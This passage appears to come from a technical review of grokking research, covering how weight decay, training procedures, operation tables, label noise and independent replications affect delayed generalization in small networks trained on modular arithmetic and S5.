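Power and colleagues also did the reverse experiment, keeping the table fixed and changing the training procedure. They compared nine procedures on S5, and weight decay was the most effective.

### How weight decay works

AdamW, the team's usual optimizer, comes from Loshchilov and Hutter's *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017). At each step, it first shrinks every weight W in proportion to its size:

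W ← W − ηλW

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. AdamW then adds the usual gradient-based update. With the team's settings, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 at every step, so a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 693 steps. The default λ in PyTorch's widely used version of AdamW is 0.01, according to *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*. At the same learning rate, that weight would take about 69,000 steps to halve and would keep 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps.

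In practice, gradient updates counteract the decay. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that gradient, so the update is rarely much larger than η, however steep the loss is. With λ = 1, a weight that the gradient keeps pushing in one direction stops growing at a size of about 1, where the decay and the update are both 0.001 per step and cancel. With λ = 0.01, it could grow to about 100. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the updates largely cancel each other and the weight settles much closer to zero.

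An older method adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as weight decay. With Adam it doesn't, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient together with the rest of the loss gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter applied the decay separately from this rescaling, so that all weights shrink at the same rate. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the optimizer and learning rate.

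### Nine training procedures on S5

| Procedure | Settings |
|---|---|
| Plain Adam | Learning rate 0.001, batches of up to 512 equations, no decay |
| Lower learning rate | Plain Adam at 0.0003 |
| Higher learning rate | Plain Adam at 0.003 |
| Full batch | Adam with the whole training set at every step |
| Full batch with noisy updates | As above, plus a random number added to each weight's update |
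| Noisy weights | Adam, with random numbers of typical size 0.01 added to the weights |
| Dropout | Adam, with a random 10% of certain internal signals set to zero |
| Decay towards zero | AdamW with λ = 1 |
| Decay towards the initial weights | AdamW with λ = 1, pulling each weight back to its starting value |

The network fitted its training set within 1,000 to 10,000 steps with every procedure, so the procedures differed in how well the network generalized. For each procedure, Power and colleagues drew a data-efficiency curve, which plots the best validation accuracy reached within 100,000 steps against the training fraction. They used three random seeds.

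Weight decay towards zero more than halved the number of equations the network needed, compared with most of the other procedures. Noise from small batches also helped, as did random noise added to the updates or weights. The network generalized only when the learning rate was within a range of about one order of magnitude. The rates in the table span a factor of ten, so the published curves don't show what happened outside that range. Even with full-batch Adam and no noise or weight decay, the network generalized to some extent when the training set contained most of the equations.

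The last procedure in the table, which pulls the weights back towards their random starting values, helps to explain why decay works. It helped, though less than decay towards zero. Power and colleagues concluded that near-zero weights suit these tasks but that this explains only part of the benefit, since otherwise decay towards random values shouldn't help. The test doesn't isolate the effect of small weights well, because networks usually start with small random weights, so decay towards the starting values also keeps the weights small.

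The comparison may also overstate the advantage of weight decay. The team had picked its standard settings, which include λ = 1, partly for their performance on S5. It reports only one strength of dropout and one strength of each kind of added noise, and better choices might have narrowed the gap.

### Less data or a shorter delay?

A data-efficiency curve shows how much data a network needs to generalize within a fixed number of steps, but not how long the delay lasts. A network trained on half the table might fail to generalize within 100,000 steps but succeed after a million, as the division run did.

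Anything that speeds up generalization also lets smaller training sets succeed before the limit. But near 25–30% of the S5 table, each percentage point of data changed the time to generalization by 40–50%, so generalizing ten times as fast would lower the required fraction by only 6 or 7 points. To halve it from, say, 60% to 30%, weight decay would have to speed up generalization more than ten-thousandfold. Either the rate is much lower for networks without weight decay, which is quite possible because the team measured it with their standard settings, or weight decay also reduces the minimum amount of data needed.

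To measure how weight decay affects the delay, an experimenter has to keep the data fixed and let the slow runs finish. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) came close in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They ran OpenAI's published code on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, with weight decay λ set to 0, 1 or 2 and the other settings unchanged. With λ = 1, the network reached 99% test accuracy after 3,398 steps on average, over eight runs. With λ = 2, it took 1,528 steps, and there was no pronounced period of overfitting. Without weight decay, some runs didn't generalize until after step 500,000, about 150 times as long as with λ = 1.

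After 6,000 steps, the networks without weight decay averaged 32.5% on the test set, far above chance. That score doesn't show that they had begun to learn addition, because a network trained on 40% of the table would score about 40% if it had learned only to ignore the order of the two numbers. All the runs used 10% dropout, so even those without weight decay had some regularization, the general name for measures that discourage overfitting.

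### The claim that weight decay is essential

The original paper doesn't show that grokking requires weight decay, though some later papers cite it for that claim. Its best-known curve comes from the division run, which had no weight decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites Power and colleagues when it says that grokking was first reported on small algorithmic datasets "where weight decay proved essential". *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) more accurately describes weight decay as the most effective intervention that Power and colleagues found, although they compared interventions by the amount of data needed.

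The idea that grokking requires weight decay may owe more to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). Their transformers did not generalize on modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularization, and they took much longer with weaker decay. They describe this as evidence that weight decay is necessary for grokking, but it shows only that their networks needed some form of regularization to generalize in the training time they had.

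There are several counterexamples besides the division run. Prieto and colleagues trained networks without attention that grokked modular addition with no weight decay. Their weights had the same sort of regular wave pattern that Nanda and colleagues found in theirs. Andrey Gromov's replication used no regularization either. In *When Data Falls Short*, networks trained with plain Adam on modular addition and subtraction generalized late while their weights kept growing. Those were "student" networks, which learn partly from the outputs of a network that has already generalized, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary training.

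According to Prieto and colleagues, a network trained without weight decay can stop learning when rounding reduces its gradient to zero, so the failure depends partly on the computer's numerical precision. They demonstrated this on MNIST with networks whose initial weights were 100 times larger than usual. Without weight decay, rounding eventually affected every training example and the networks stopped improving. With it, the weights shrank, the rounding problem eased and generalization resumed.

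### How the delay depends on the strength of decay

Stronger weight decay generally makes networks generalize sooner. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) found this on modular addition and also found that larger initial weights delay generalization. In *Some thoughts on Grokking*, Kitouni shows that a small network learns addition modulo 53 much sooner with a weight decay λ of 5 than with 0.03.

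In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) predicted that the time to generalize is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. If a network can generalize only once its weights have shrunk to a certain size, and only weight decay is changing them, they reach that size after a fixed number of half-lives. Halving λ doubles the half-life, and therefore the time to generalize.

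The largest test of this rule is by Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. They trained 7,560 small networks without attention on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 decay strengths. Each network trained on 368 of the 529 equations for 24,000 steps. All of them had the same initial weights and training set, so any differences came from the two settings. However, this also means that all the results depend on one set of initial weights and one split of the data.

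With weak weight decay and a low learning rate, the networks memorized the training set but did not generalize within 24,000 steps. They began to generalize within that limit once the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, passed about 0.00011. At that value, decay alone would take a weight through nearly four half-lives in 24,000 steps. Among the networks that generalized, the time to first reach 10% test accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ), so doubling the learning rate shortened it about as much as doubling the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues found the same relationship in 1,890 small transformers, which typically reached 80% accuracy after about 1.3 half-lives.

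Unlike OpenAI's networks, these used plain gradient descent and a squared-error loss. But the reruns of OpenAI's code, with AdamW, also fit the rule. Their average times were 3,398 steps (4.9 half-lives) with λ = 1 and 1,528 steps (4.4 half-lives) with λ = 2.

Manir and Rupa varied λ over a wider range, with three seeds for each value, again training on 20% of the addition table modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps. The table below adds half-lives calculated from their learning rates. The half-lives for the network without attention account for its optimizer's momentum, which carries each update forward over later steps and makes decay about ten times as fast.

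| Network | λ | Half-life (steps) | Runs that generalized | Mean delay (steps) | Delay in half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0.00001 | 231,000 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| No attention | 0.00005 | 46,200 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 8.4 |
| No attention | 0.0001 | 23,100 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 9.5 |
| No attention | 0.0005 | 4,620 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 9.8 |
| No attention | 0.001 | 2,310 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 11 |
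| No attention | 0.002 | 1,160 | 0 of 3 (didn't fit training set) | – | – |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 69,300 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 6,930 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 | 29 |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 1,390 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 | 25 |
| Transformer | 1 | 693 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 63 |
| Transformer | 2 | 346 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 | 189 |
| Transformer | 5 | 138 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 174 |

The network without attention follows the rule well. Over a twentyfold range of λ, its delay stays between about 8 and 11 half-lives, even though the number of steps changes by a factor of 15. Manir and Rupa conclude from the failures with the weakest decay that too little decay prevents generalization, but those runs may have stopped too soon. With λ = 0.00001, the limit of 400,000 steps is less than two half-lives, and a delay of nine half-lives would take about 2 million steps. The transformer with λ = 0.01 would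 need a similar number.

For the transformer, the rule holds between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 but not above that range, where stronger decay has no clear benefit. Manir and Rupa call λ = 5 the best setting because of its 24,000-step delay, but three seeds are too few to rank these settings. With five seeds, the mean delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5, and the λ = 5 runs varied more.

The rule must also fail for very weak decay, because at λ = 0 it predicts that a network will never generalize, and some networks do. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark saw a sign of this failure in a transformer learning modular addition, which generalized sooner than the rule predicted when decay was very low. They suggest that training may favour simpler solutions to some extent even without explicit regularization.

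### When decay is too strong

If weight decay is too strong, the network can't fit its training data. In Manir and Rupa's experiment, the network without attention did best with λ = 0.001, but with λ = 0.002 it didn't reach 99% training accuracy within 60,000 steps on any seed. Those runs have no delay to measure, so a plot of the delay alone wouldn't show the failure.

Pracher and colleagues distinguish failed networks that never fitted the training set from those that fitted it and then forgot it. One network reached 94.8% training accuracy but ended at 20.4%. Their theory also predicts a slowdown as weight decay approaches the strength at which the network can no longer generalize. The required learning rate rises more and more steeply near this limit, and the boundary on their map bends in this way.

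The limit depends on the network. With λ = 0.002 and the same learning rate and width, Manir and Rupa's two-layer network generalized in four runs out of five, but their four-layer network never did. Wang, Ying and Kanamori tried a smaller version of OpenAI's transformer, with one layer and a width of 64. Its mean test accuracy after 6,000 steps fell from 80.5% with λ = 1 to 16.7% with λ = 2, although the standard network had generalized fastest with λ = 2. A larger version, with three layers and a width of 256, averaged 61.0% with λ = 1 and 52.9% with λ = 2.

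The effect of weight decay also depends on the task. *NeuralGrok* (2025) used λ = 0.001 for ordinary training because λ = 0.01 prevented the network from fitting the data in all four experiments. It also tested both values with a method for speeding up grokking. The stronger decay helped on addition modulo 97, but with it the network couldn't learn a harder five-input problem, *ac* + *bd* − *e* (mod 7), at all in the same number of steps.

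Wang, Yao and colleagues found that increasing weight decay made a network forget arbitrary answers before it stopped learning properly. They trained a two-layer network on 80% of a modular addition table after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random ones. Without decay, the network learned all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and scored 0% on the test set. With a decay of 0.0001, it got nearly everything right on the test set while still remembering the wrong answers. With 0.0005, it generalized well and forgot the wrong answers, and with 0.001 it didn't learn properly.

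### Holding the weights at a fixed size

If decay works by shrinking the weights, networks might generalize when their weights reach a particular size. Manir and Rupa found some support for this in five networks of the same width, including two transformers. When each network generalized, the typical size of its weights (their root mean square) was between 0.016 and 0.025, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. But they ran each network only once, and reaching that size may not be what causes generalization.

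To test the idea, Truong and colleagues trained a network without attention on 40% of the addition table modulo 59, with λ = 1. Its weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, rose during memorization and then fell. The network generalized when the norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the runs from the same initial weights, but after memorization they rescaled all the weights at every step to keep the norm fixed. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy over 16 seeds, at the lowest and highest of their four learning rates.

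| Fixed weight norm | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (85% of the natural value) | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 (100%) | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (115%) | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (130%) | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at all four norms, so no particular norm was necessary, but the norm strongly affected how long they took. In a finer series of runs, each additional 10% in the norm roughly doubled the time, up to 125% of the natural value. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. Holding the norm at its natural value made little difference compared with ordinary training, so the rescaling itself wasn't causing the delay. Changing the norm once without holding it there also had little effect, because the network soon drifted back.

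The rescaling also cancels weight decay, since decay shrinks all of these weights by the same factor and the rescaling restores them. The networks therefore generalized without their weights shrinking overall after memorization. In ordinary training, decay may help mainly by shrinking the weights to a size at which networks generalize quickly.

Truong and colleagues argue that the slow runs with large norms show an effect that no setting of weight decay could produce. But their comparison included only networks with λ of 1 or more. Elsewhere they report that networks with λ = 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, the same as in the 115% runs, so weaker decay can evidently reach at least some of these states.

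They also tested a one-layer transformer and found that the result depended on layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, so making the earlier weights larger hardly changes the output. Without layer normalization, the delay rose even more steeply with the norm, from 718 steps at 85% of the natural value to 73,966 at 115%. With layer normalization, they fixed the norm of one group of weights at a time, and holding the output weights above their natural size at most doubled the delay.

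## Comparisons across operation tables

Power and colleagues also kept the training procedure fixed and changed the table, using nine operations on the numbers 0 to 96 and three on the elements of S5. They drew a data-efficiency curve for each, again with three seeds and a limit of 100,000 steps. The networks needed larger training fractions for operations that seemed more complicated or less symmetrical.

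This comparison is less controlled than the experiments on S5 alone, because a new operation can also change the number of equations and how often each answer occurs. The team had tuned its settings on modular addition and the S5 product, which may have put the other tables at a disadvantage. The averages can also mislead, since a mean of 67% could come from two networks that learned the whole table and one that learned nothing.

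### Operations that ignore order

An operation is symmetric if swapping the two inputs never changes the answer. Symmetric operations such as x + y and x² + xy + y² tended to need less data than similar operations that are not symmetric, such as x − y and x² + xy + y² + x.

Power and colleagues suggested a reason that depends on the architecture. A transformer can use positional embeddings, lists of numbers that mark each token's place in the equation, to tell the two operands apart. It can learn a symmetric operation simply by ignoring these embeddings.

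*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) points out that symmetry also makes the training set more informative for any network, since each equation also provides the answer with its inputs swapped. With 30% of a symmetric table, a network that ignores order has the answers to about 51% of it. Subtraction has a similar shortcut, because swapping the inputs negates the answer. Modulo 97, for example, 60 − 50 is 10 and 50 − 60 is 87, which is equivalent to −10. But a network can use this shortcut only after learning which number is the negative of which.

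Later results show how much a network can gain from symmetry alone. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on many operations modulo 97, with three seeds and up to 300,000 steps. For operations the network didn't learn, the table gives the best test accuracy.

| Operation | 30% of table | 50% | 70% | 90% |
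|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + y)² | learned | learned | learned | learned |
| x² + xy + y² | 34% | 56% | 74% | learned |
| x² + xy + y² + x | 4.8% | 10% | 17% | 67% |
| x³ + xy | 4.9% | 11% | 14% | learned |
| x³ + xy² + y | 4.0% | 10% | 13% | 18% |

At training fractions up to 70%, the scores for x² + xy + y² are only a few points above the training fraction, which is roughly what a network would score by learning only that the order of x and y doesn't matter. Adding x to the formula makes order matter, and the score at a 30% training fraction falls from 34% to 4.8%. A middling score on a symmetric table is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything about the operation beyond its symmetry.

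### Multiplication as renamed addition

Since the network receives only arbitrary tokens, two tables that differ only in the names of their symbols are the same task. Power and colleagues used this to argue that multiplication modulo a prime *p*, excluding 0, is the same task as addition modulo *p* − 1.

The argument is easiest to follow modulo 7. The number 3 is a primitive root of 7, which means that its powers run through all the numbers from 1 to 6:

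| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 (mod 7) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents. For example, 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 (mod 7). Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³ (mod 7), the exponents add to 5, and 3⁵ is also 5 (mod 7). The exponents wrap round at 6 because 3⁶ is 1 (mod 7). So for 4 × 5, which is 6 (mod 7), the exponents 4 and 5 add to 9, or 3 (mod 6), and 3³ is 6 (mod 7). Replacing each number from 1 to 6 with its exponent therefore turns the multiplication table modulo 7 into the addition table modulo 6.

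Dividing powers of the same number subtracts their exponents. Modulo 7, 5 is 3⁵ and 6 is 3³, so 5/6 is 3², which is 2. Every prime has a primitive root, a number whose powers give all the non-zero values, so division of non-zero numbers modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed.

Power and colleagues found that subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data. The two tables weren't exact copies, because the subtraction was modulo 97 rather than 96 and the division table had 96 extra equations with a numerator of 0. But they were close enough that a large difference in the data needed would have been hard to explain. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) supports this argument by proving that, for gradient-based training on one version of modular addition, a permuted version of the dataset is exactly as hard to learn as the original.

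A transformer normally uses one embedding per symbol wherever it appears, so renaming makes no difference only if each symbol gets the same new name in both positions. Subtraction is addition with only the second operand renamed, from y to −y, and 2x + y is addition with only the first renamed, from x to 2x. Furuta and colleagues' transformer learned x + y from 30% of the table but needed 50% for 2x + y. Renaming a single operand should make no difference in a network with separate input weights for each operand, such as the one in Gromov (2023), *Grokking modular arithmetic*. This fits the OpenAI team's suspicion that the benefit of symmetry depends partly on the architecture.

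Furuta and colleagues also took a transformer that had learned multiplication, froze everything except the embeddings and output weights, and trained those on addition. It generalized sooner than a new network, as did a transformer moved from addition to multiplication. When they instead froze the embeddings and trained the rest, embeddings from one operation hindered learning the other. They found the successful transfer surprising, but the renaming argument would suggest it, because addition and multiplication need different names for the numbers and can share most of the computation that combines them.

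### A mixed operation and a failed polynomial

One of the team's tables defined x ∘ y as x/y when y was odd and x − y when y was even. So 5 ∘ 3 was 34, as in the division table, while 5 ∘ 4 was 1. The tokens did not mark numbers as odd or even, so the networks had to learn from the equations which rule applied to each y. They also had to use x in two unrelated ways. The networks learned this table, which shows that they could generalize without the structure of a single group.

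The networks memorized the training equations for x³ + xy² + y but didn't generalize within 100,000 steps at any training fraction up to 95%. Lack of capacity can't be the reason, since they could memorize almost the whole table.

Power and colleagues wrote that the data is effectively random to such a network, but the table does contain regularities. For example, changing the sign of both inputs changes the sign of the answer, so 1 ∘ 1 is 3 and 96 ∘ 96 is 94, or −3. A network trained on 95% of the table could answer about 95% of the held-out equations using this rule alone.

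Later work has confirmed the failure. Gromov's two-layer network without attention never exceeded 1% accuracy on held-out data after training on 90% of the table. Furuta and colleagues reached 18% with the same fraction and three times OpenAI's usual step limit. They also trained a network on this polynomial and (x + y)³ together. Accuracy rose but levelled off well before the network had learned the table.

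The length of the formula doesn't explain the difficulty. In *Learning words in groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) trained a small network on an 11-letter product of two elements and their inverses in the group of 16 symmetries of a regular octagon. When the network was trained on 60% of the table, its median test accuracy over 20 runs was 100%, although the table has only 256 entries.

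Furuta and colleagues attribute the difference to factorization. Their network learned (x + y)², which is x² + 2xy + y², from 30% of the table, but needed 80% for x² + xy + y². They call the second expression non-factorizable, but modulo 97 it equals (x − 35y)(x − 61y), so whether an expression factors can't be quite the right criterion.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) offers a more precise one. It proposes that networks can learn any operation of the form

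h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)) (mod *p*)

A network can compute some of these operations by looking up one number for x and another for y, adding them modulo a fixed number, and looking up the answer for the sum. This works for addition, x² + y² and (x + y)². It also works for multiplication, except in equations with 0, because the other numbers can be written as powers of a single base and their exponents added.

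The evidence comes from pairs of operations that differ by one term. A two-layer network trained on half of each table gave these results:

| Operation (mod 97) | Test accuracy | Extra term | Test accuracy with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | + xy | 2.27% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | − x² | 3.93% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | − y | 72.32% |

The operation x³ + xy² + y lacks this form. When x is 0, the answer is y, so that row of the table contains 97 different answers. In a table of the proposed form, this could happen only if g₂ gave a different number for every y and h gave a different answer for every total. Changing x would then only shift all the totals by the same amount, so every row would have 97 different answers. But when x is 1, both y = 1 and y = 95 give 3.

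The proposal explains why the polynomial lacks an easy solution, but it can't explain the whole failure, because networks learn some operations outside the form. Furuta and colleagues' network learned x² + xy + y² from 80% of the table and x³ + xy from 90%. The table that switches between division and subtraction is another exception, because no single renaming turns both halves into sums. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* leaves a proof as an open problem.

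Training seems to be the obstacle, because suitable weights exist for similar polynomials. The same paper describes a network built by hand, with one part to calculate each term and another to add the results. This network scores 100% on three polynomials that ordinary networks fail to learn, including 2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³ (mod 97).

### Wrong answers in the training set

Power and colleagues also tested how false equations affect generalization. They gave between 10 and 3,000 training equations the answers to other training equations, and kept the validation set correct. A network might then learn the rule and ignore the false equations, or it might fit them and stop generalizing, because a rule with thousands of exceptions is more complicated than the rule alone.

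Every run reached 100% training accuracy at some point, including on the false equations, and the number of false equations had little effect on how long this took. Up to 1,000 false equations also had little effect on generalization. In a training set made from half of the addition table, 1,000 would be about a fifth of the equations. Larger numbers narrowed the range of training fractions at which the networks generalized. A network can therefore memorize hundreds of false equations and still apply the rule to equations it hasn't seen.

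Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, found that networks can also correct false equations. They trained a two-layer network without attention on half of the addition table modulo 97, and gave random answers to 35% of the training equations, or about 1,650. The result depended on the strength of weight decay, λ:

- With no decay, the network fitted the false equations and scored close to 100% on the test set.
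- With λ = 5, it still generalized but fitted only some of the false equations.
- With λ = 15, it scored about 100% on the test set and only about 65% on the training set, because it gave the true sums for the false equations.
- With λ = 20, it learned to add and then forgot everything as its weights shrank towards zero.

These results don't contradict those of Power and colleagues at OpenAI. With regularization, Doshi and colleagues' networks typically fitted the false equations first and unlearned them later. Power and colleagues report that their networks reached 100% training accuracy, but not whether they stayed there.

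The training setups also differed in ways that affect how long a network keeps its exceptions. With λ = 15 and a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay removes 15% of each weight at every step, compared with 0.1% under OpenAI's standard settings. Doshi and colleagues also used squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. When they switched to cross-entropy, the network corrected false equations only within a narrow range of decay strengths. This is probably because cross-entropy, unlike squared error, has no upper limit when a network confidently gives the true sum for a false equation, so the network is strongly pushed to memorize the false answer. The type of network seems to matter less, since one-layer transformers trained with squared error also corrected false equations when the decay was strong enough.

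Doshi and colleagues partly separated the memorized exceptions from the rule inside the network trained without weight decay. Some of its neurons had weights that rose and fell in regular waves across the numbers 0 to 96, and others had irregular weights. When the researchers removed the irregular neurons first, the network gave fewer of the memorized false answers, while test accuracy stayed high. When they removed the regular neurons first, test accuracy fell, but the network still gave the false answers.

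### Pictures of the output weights

Power and colleagues also looked for structure in the output-layer weights of networks trained on modular addition and S5. This layer holds a list of weights for each symbol and uses it to calculate that symbol's score. They plotted each list as a point in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar lists close together.

On the addition map, the numbers formed a loop when the team joined each one to the number 8 places further on: 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 96, then 7, 15, 23 and so on. Since 97 is prime, the line passes through every number before it returns to 0. Weights that vary in waves would explain the steps of 8. A wave with 12 cycles between 0 and 97 completes 96/97 of a cycle in 8 steps, so it has almost the same value at numbers 8 apart.

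On the S5 map, the rearrangements clustered by coset. A subgroup is a set of elements that forms a group by itself, and a coset is the set you get by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. On a 12-hour clock, 0, 3, 6 and 9 form a subgroup under addition, and adding 1 to each gives the coset 1, 4, 7 and 10.

The subgroup in the S5 picture consists of the ten rotations and reflections of a pentagon. Five people at a round table can be moved in ten ways that leave everyone with the same two neighbours, by rotating the circle or reversing it. The 120 possible seatings therefore divide into 12 sets of ten, and each set is a coset. The clusters in the picture were cosets of this subgroup or of the equivalent ones that start from a different order round the table.

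The tokens carry no information about circles or cosets, so if the patterns are real, the network must have learned them from the equations. But the team found clear patterns only in some networks, more often in those trained with weight decay, and t-SNE can distort shapes and distances. The pictures also can't show whether a network uses the structure to compute its answers, or when the structure appeared during training.

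Later analyses confirmed the circular structure for addition. Gromov constructed wave-shaped weights that let a network add correctly modulo *p*, and found that trained networks learn nearly the same weights. For groups like S5, Shutman and colleagues credit an earlier study with finding the equivalent of these waves. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) analyses networks trained on such groups in terms of cosets.

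## Independent replications

All the results in the original paper come from one team. If a mistake in OpenAI's code caused grokking, networks that other people wrote from scratch shouldn't show it. By early 2023, several people outside OpenAI had written their own. Some posted the code with a short note on their results, and others used theirs for research papers.

### Informal reruns

Charlie Snell's rerun is the earliest with a known date. Snell created the code repository on 17 November 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *Sea-Snell / grokking*, and made seven of its ten commits that year. The OpenAI team didn't post its paper on arXiv until January 2022, so Snell probably started from the workshop version. Snell writes in the instructions that the code will "roughly re-create" the division graph but reports no results.

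In *Simple PyTorch Implementation of "Grokking"*, Teddy Koker called the default settings the "best (yet) attempt" to reproduce the division graph and found the results highly sensitive to optimizer settings. This fits what Power and colleagues saw on S5, where networks generalized only within a roughly tenfold range of learning rates.

Bendegúz Tóth reproduced late generalization on both division modulo 97 and S5. Tóth took the settings from the paper's appendix and chose a reasonable value wherever the paper didn't give one.

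These reruns are probably a biased sample, because people whose networks never generalized had less reason to post their code. But they still make a bug in OpenAI's code an unlikely explanation for grokking, since separately written programs are unlikely to share the same bug.

### A tenfold discrepancy

Tóth's S5 network generalized about ten times sooner than the paper's graph suggests. The most likely cause is weight decay. Tóth followed the paper's general settings, which include a weight decay of 1, but Power and colleagues used none for their division curve. This exception is easy to miss because it appears after the general settings, a list of variants and a note about a different experiment.

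For division, this mismatch could easily produce a tenfold difference. When Wang, Ying and Kanamori ran OpenAI's code on addition, some networks without weight decay took about 150 times as long as those with it. But the mismatch can't explain the gap on S5, because the team's S5 graph comes from networks trained with weight decay.

A small difference in the training fraction could explain it, since near 25–30% of the S5 table, a change of six or seven percentage points changes the time to generalization by a factor of ten. Tóth's choices for settings the paper leaves out may also have mattered. The paper describes the network only as a standard transformer with a certain depth, width and number of heads, and doesn't give the size of the initial weights, which can affect the delay. Chance could also explain it, because the random starting weights alone changed the time almost tenfold in Manir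 and Rupa's experiment.

OpenAI's instructions for the official code consist of one command to install it and one to start training, with no list of settings. Anyone who runs the code unchanged has to read the program to find out how much weight decay it applies.

### When a + b is in the training set and b + a is not

Tom Lieberum wrote another version and posted its results during an online discussion in 2022. In the first runs, on modular addition, the network reached 100% training accuracy after about 500 steps, but by then it already got almost half of the held-out equations right. It had finished generalizing by about step 2,000.

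Lieberum suspected that the random split was partly responsible, because it could put a + b in the training set and b + a in the validation set. Another participant noted that a validation accuracy of almost 50% was about what a network would get if it had learned only that order doesn't matter in addition.

The addition table modulo 97 shows why. Apart from the 97 equations that add a number to itself, it consists of 4,656 mirrored pairs, such as 60 + 50 and 50 + 60. Suppose that a random half of the 9,409 equations goes into the training set, and that the network remembers all of them, knows that order is irrelevant and otherwise guesses. On average, it would do this well:

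| Type of equation | Number of pairs | Held-out equations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with both members in training | 1,164 | 0 | – |
| Pair with one member in training | 2,328 | 2,328 | 2,328 |
| Pair with both members held out | 1,164 | 2,328 | 24 |
| Number added to itself | – | 48 | 0 or 1 |

The network would get about 2,353 of the 4,704 held-out equations right, or 50%, without working out any new sums. For other splits, the score would also be roughly the training fraction, because that is the probability that a held-out equation's mirror image is in the training set.

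The flaw affects when generalization appears to begin, but not the time to 99% accuracy, because a network can't get that far just by knowing that order doesn't matter. In Lieberum's run, only the climb from about 50% to 100% required learning to add, and the other participant placed this climb at roughly step 1,500.

One remedy is to use an operation in which order matters. Lieberum went on to test two such operations, S5 and modular division. On S5, the network took about 1,500 steps to memorize the training set. Validation accuracy rose slowly for a long time before the main rise, so generalization took either 1,000 or 2,500 steps, depending on where one starts counting. Even without the flaw, the S5 run had nothing like the long flat stretch in OpenAI's division run.

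Another remedy is to keep both members of each pair in the same set, as Liu and colleagues did by treating 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one example. This makes the task harder at the same training fraction. When half of the data is used for training, splitting the equations at random puts at least one member of 75% of the pairs in the training set, while splitting by pair puts in only 50% of the pairs. Results from the two kinds of split are therefore not directly comparable.

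An experimenter who has already used a random split can instead score the held-out equations whose mirror image is in the training set separately from the rest. The network in the table would get 100% on those equations and about 1% on the others.

### Division again, at Apple

The replication closest to the original is by Thilak, Littwin and colleagues at Apple, in *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022). They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division, with the same width and number of attention heads as OpenAI's and about 450,000 weights. They used plain Adam with no weight decay, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512. These settings match those of OpenAI's division run specifically.

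The result also matched Power and colleagues' result. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. The delay was more than 300 times as long as the fitting. Power and colleagues' descriptions of their own run imply two figures for this ratio, at least 100 and 1,000, and the replication falls between them. The validation loss fell briefly, rose for a long time and then dropped rapidly to zero.

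Thilak and colleagues also recorded the size of the weights in the network's last layer. Once the network had fitted its training data, these weights went through a repeating cycle, which the team called the slingshot:

1. The last-layer weights grow quickly. The training loss stays low, and the signals inside the network hardly change.
2. The training loss suddenly spikes, and the network gets some training examples wrong again.
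3. The weights stop growing, the loss fluctuates, and the internal signals change rapidly.

Without regularization, validation accuracy almost always began to rise sharply at the start of a slingshot. Slingshots also occurred in networks without attention and in image classifiers. They appeared with Adam and two related optimizers but not with plain gradient descent.

To test the connection, Thilak and colleagues varied ε, a tiny constant that Adam adds to the typical size of a gradient before dividing by it, to prevent division by zero. With small values of ε, the networks had more slingshots and generalized sooner. With the largest value, 10⁻⁵, the division network had no slingshots and showed no sign of generalizing after 500,000 steps. On the other operation tables, some networks had slingshots but didn't grok.

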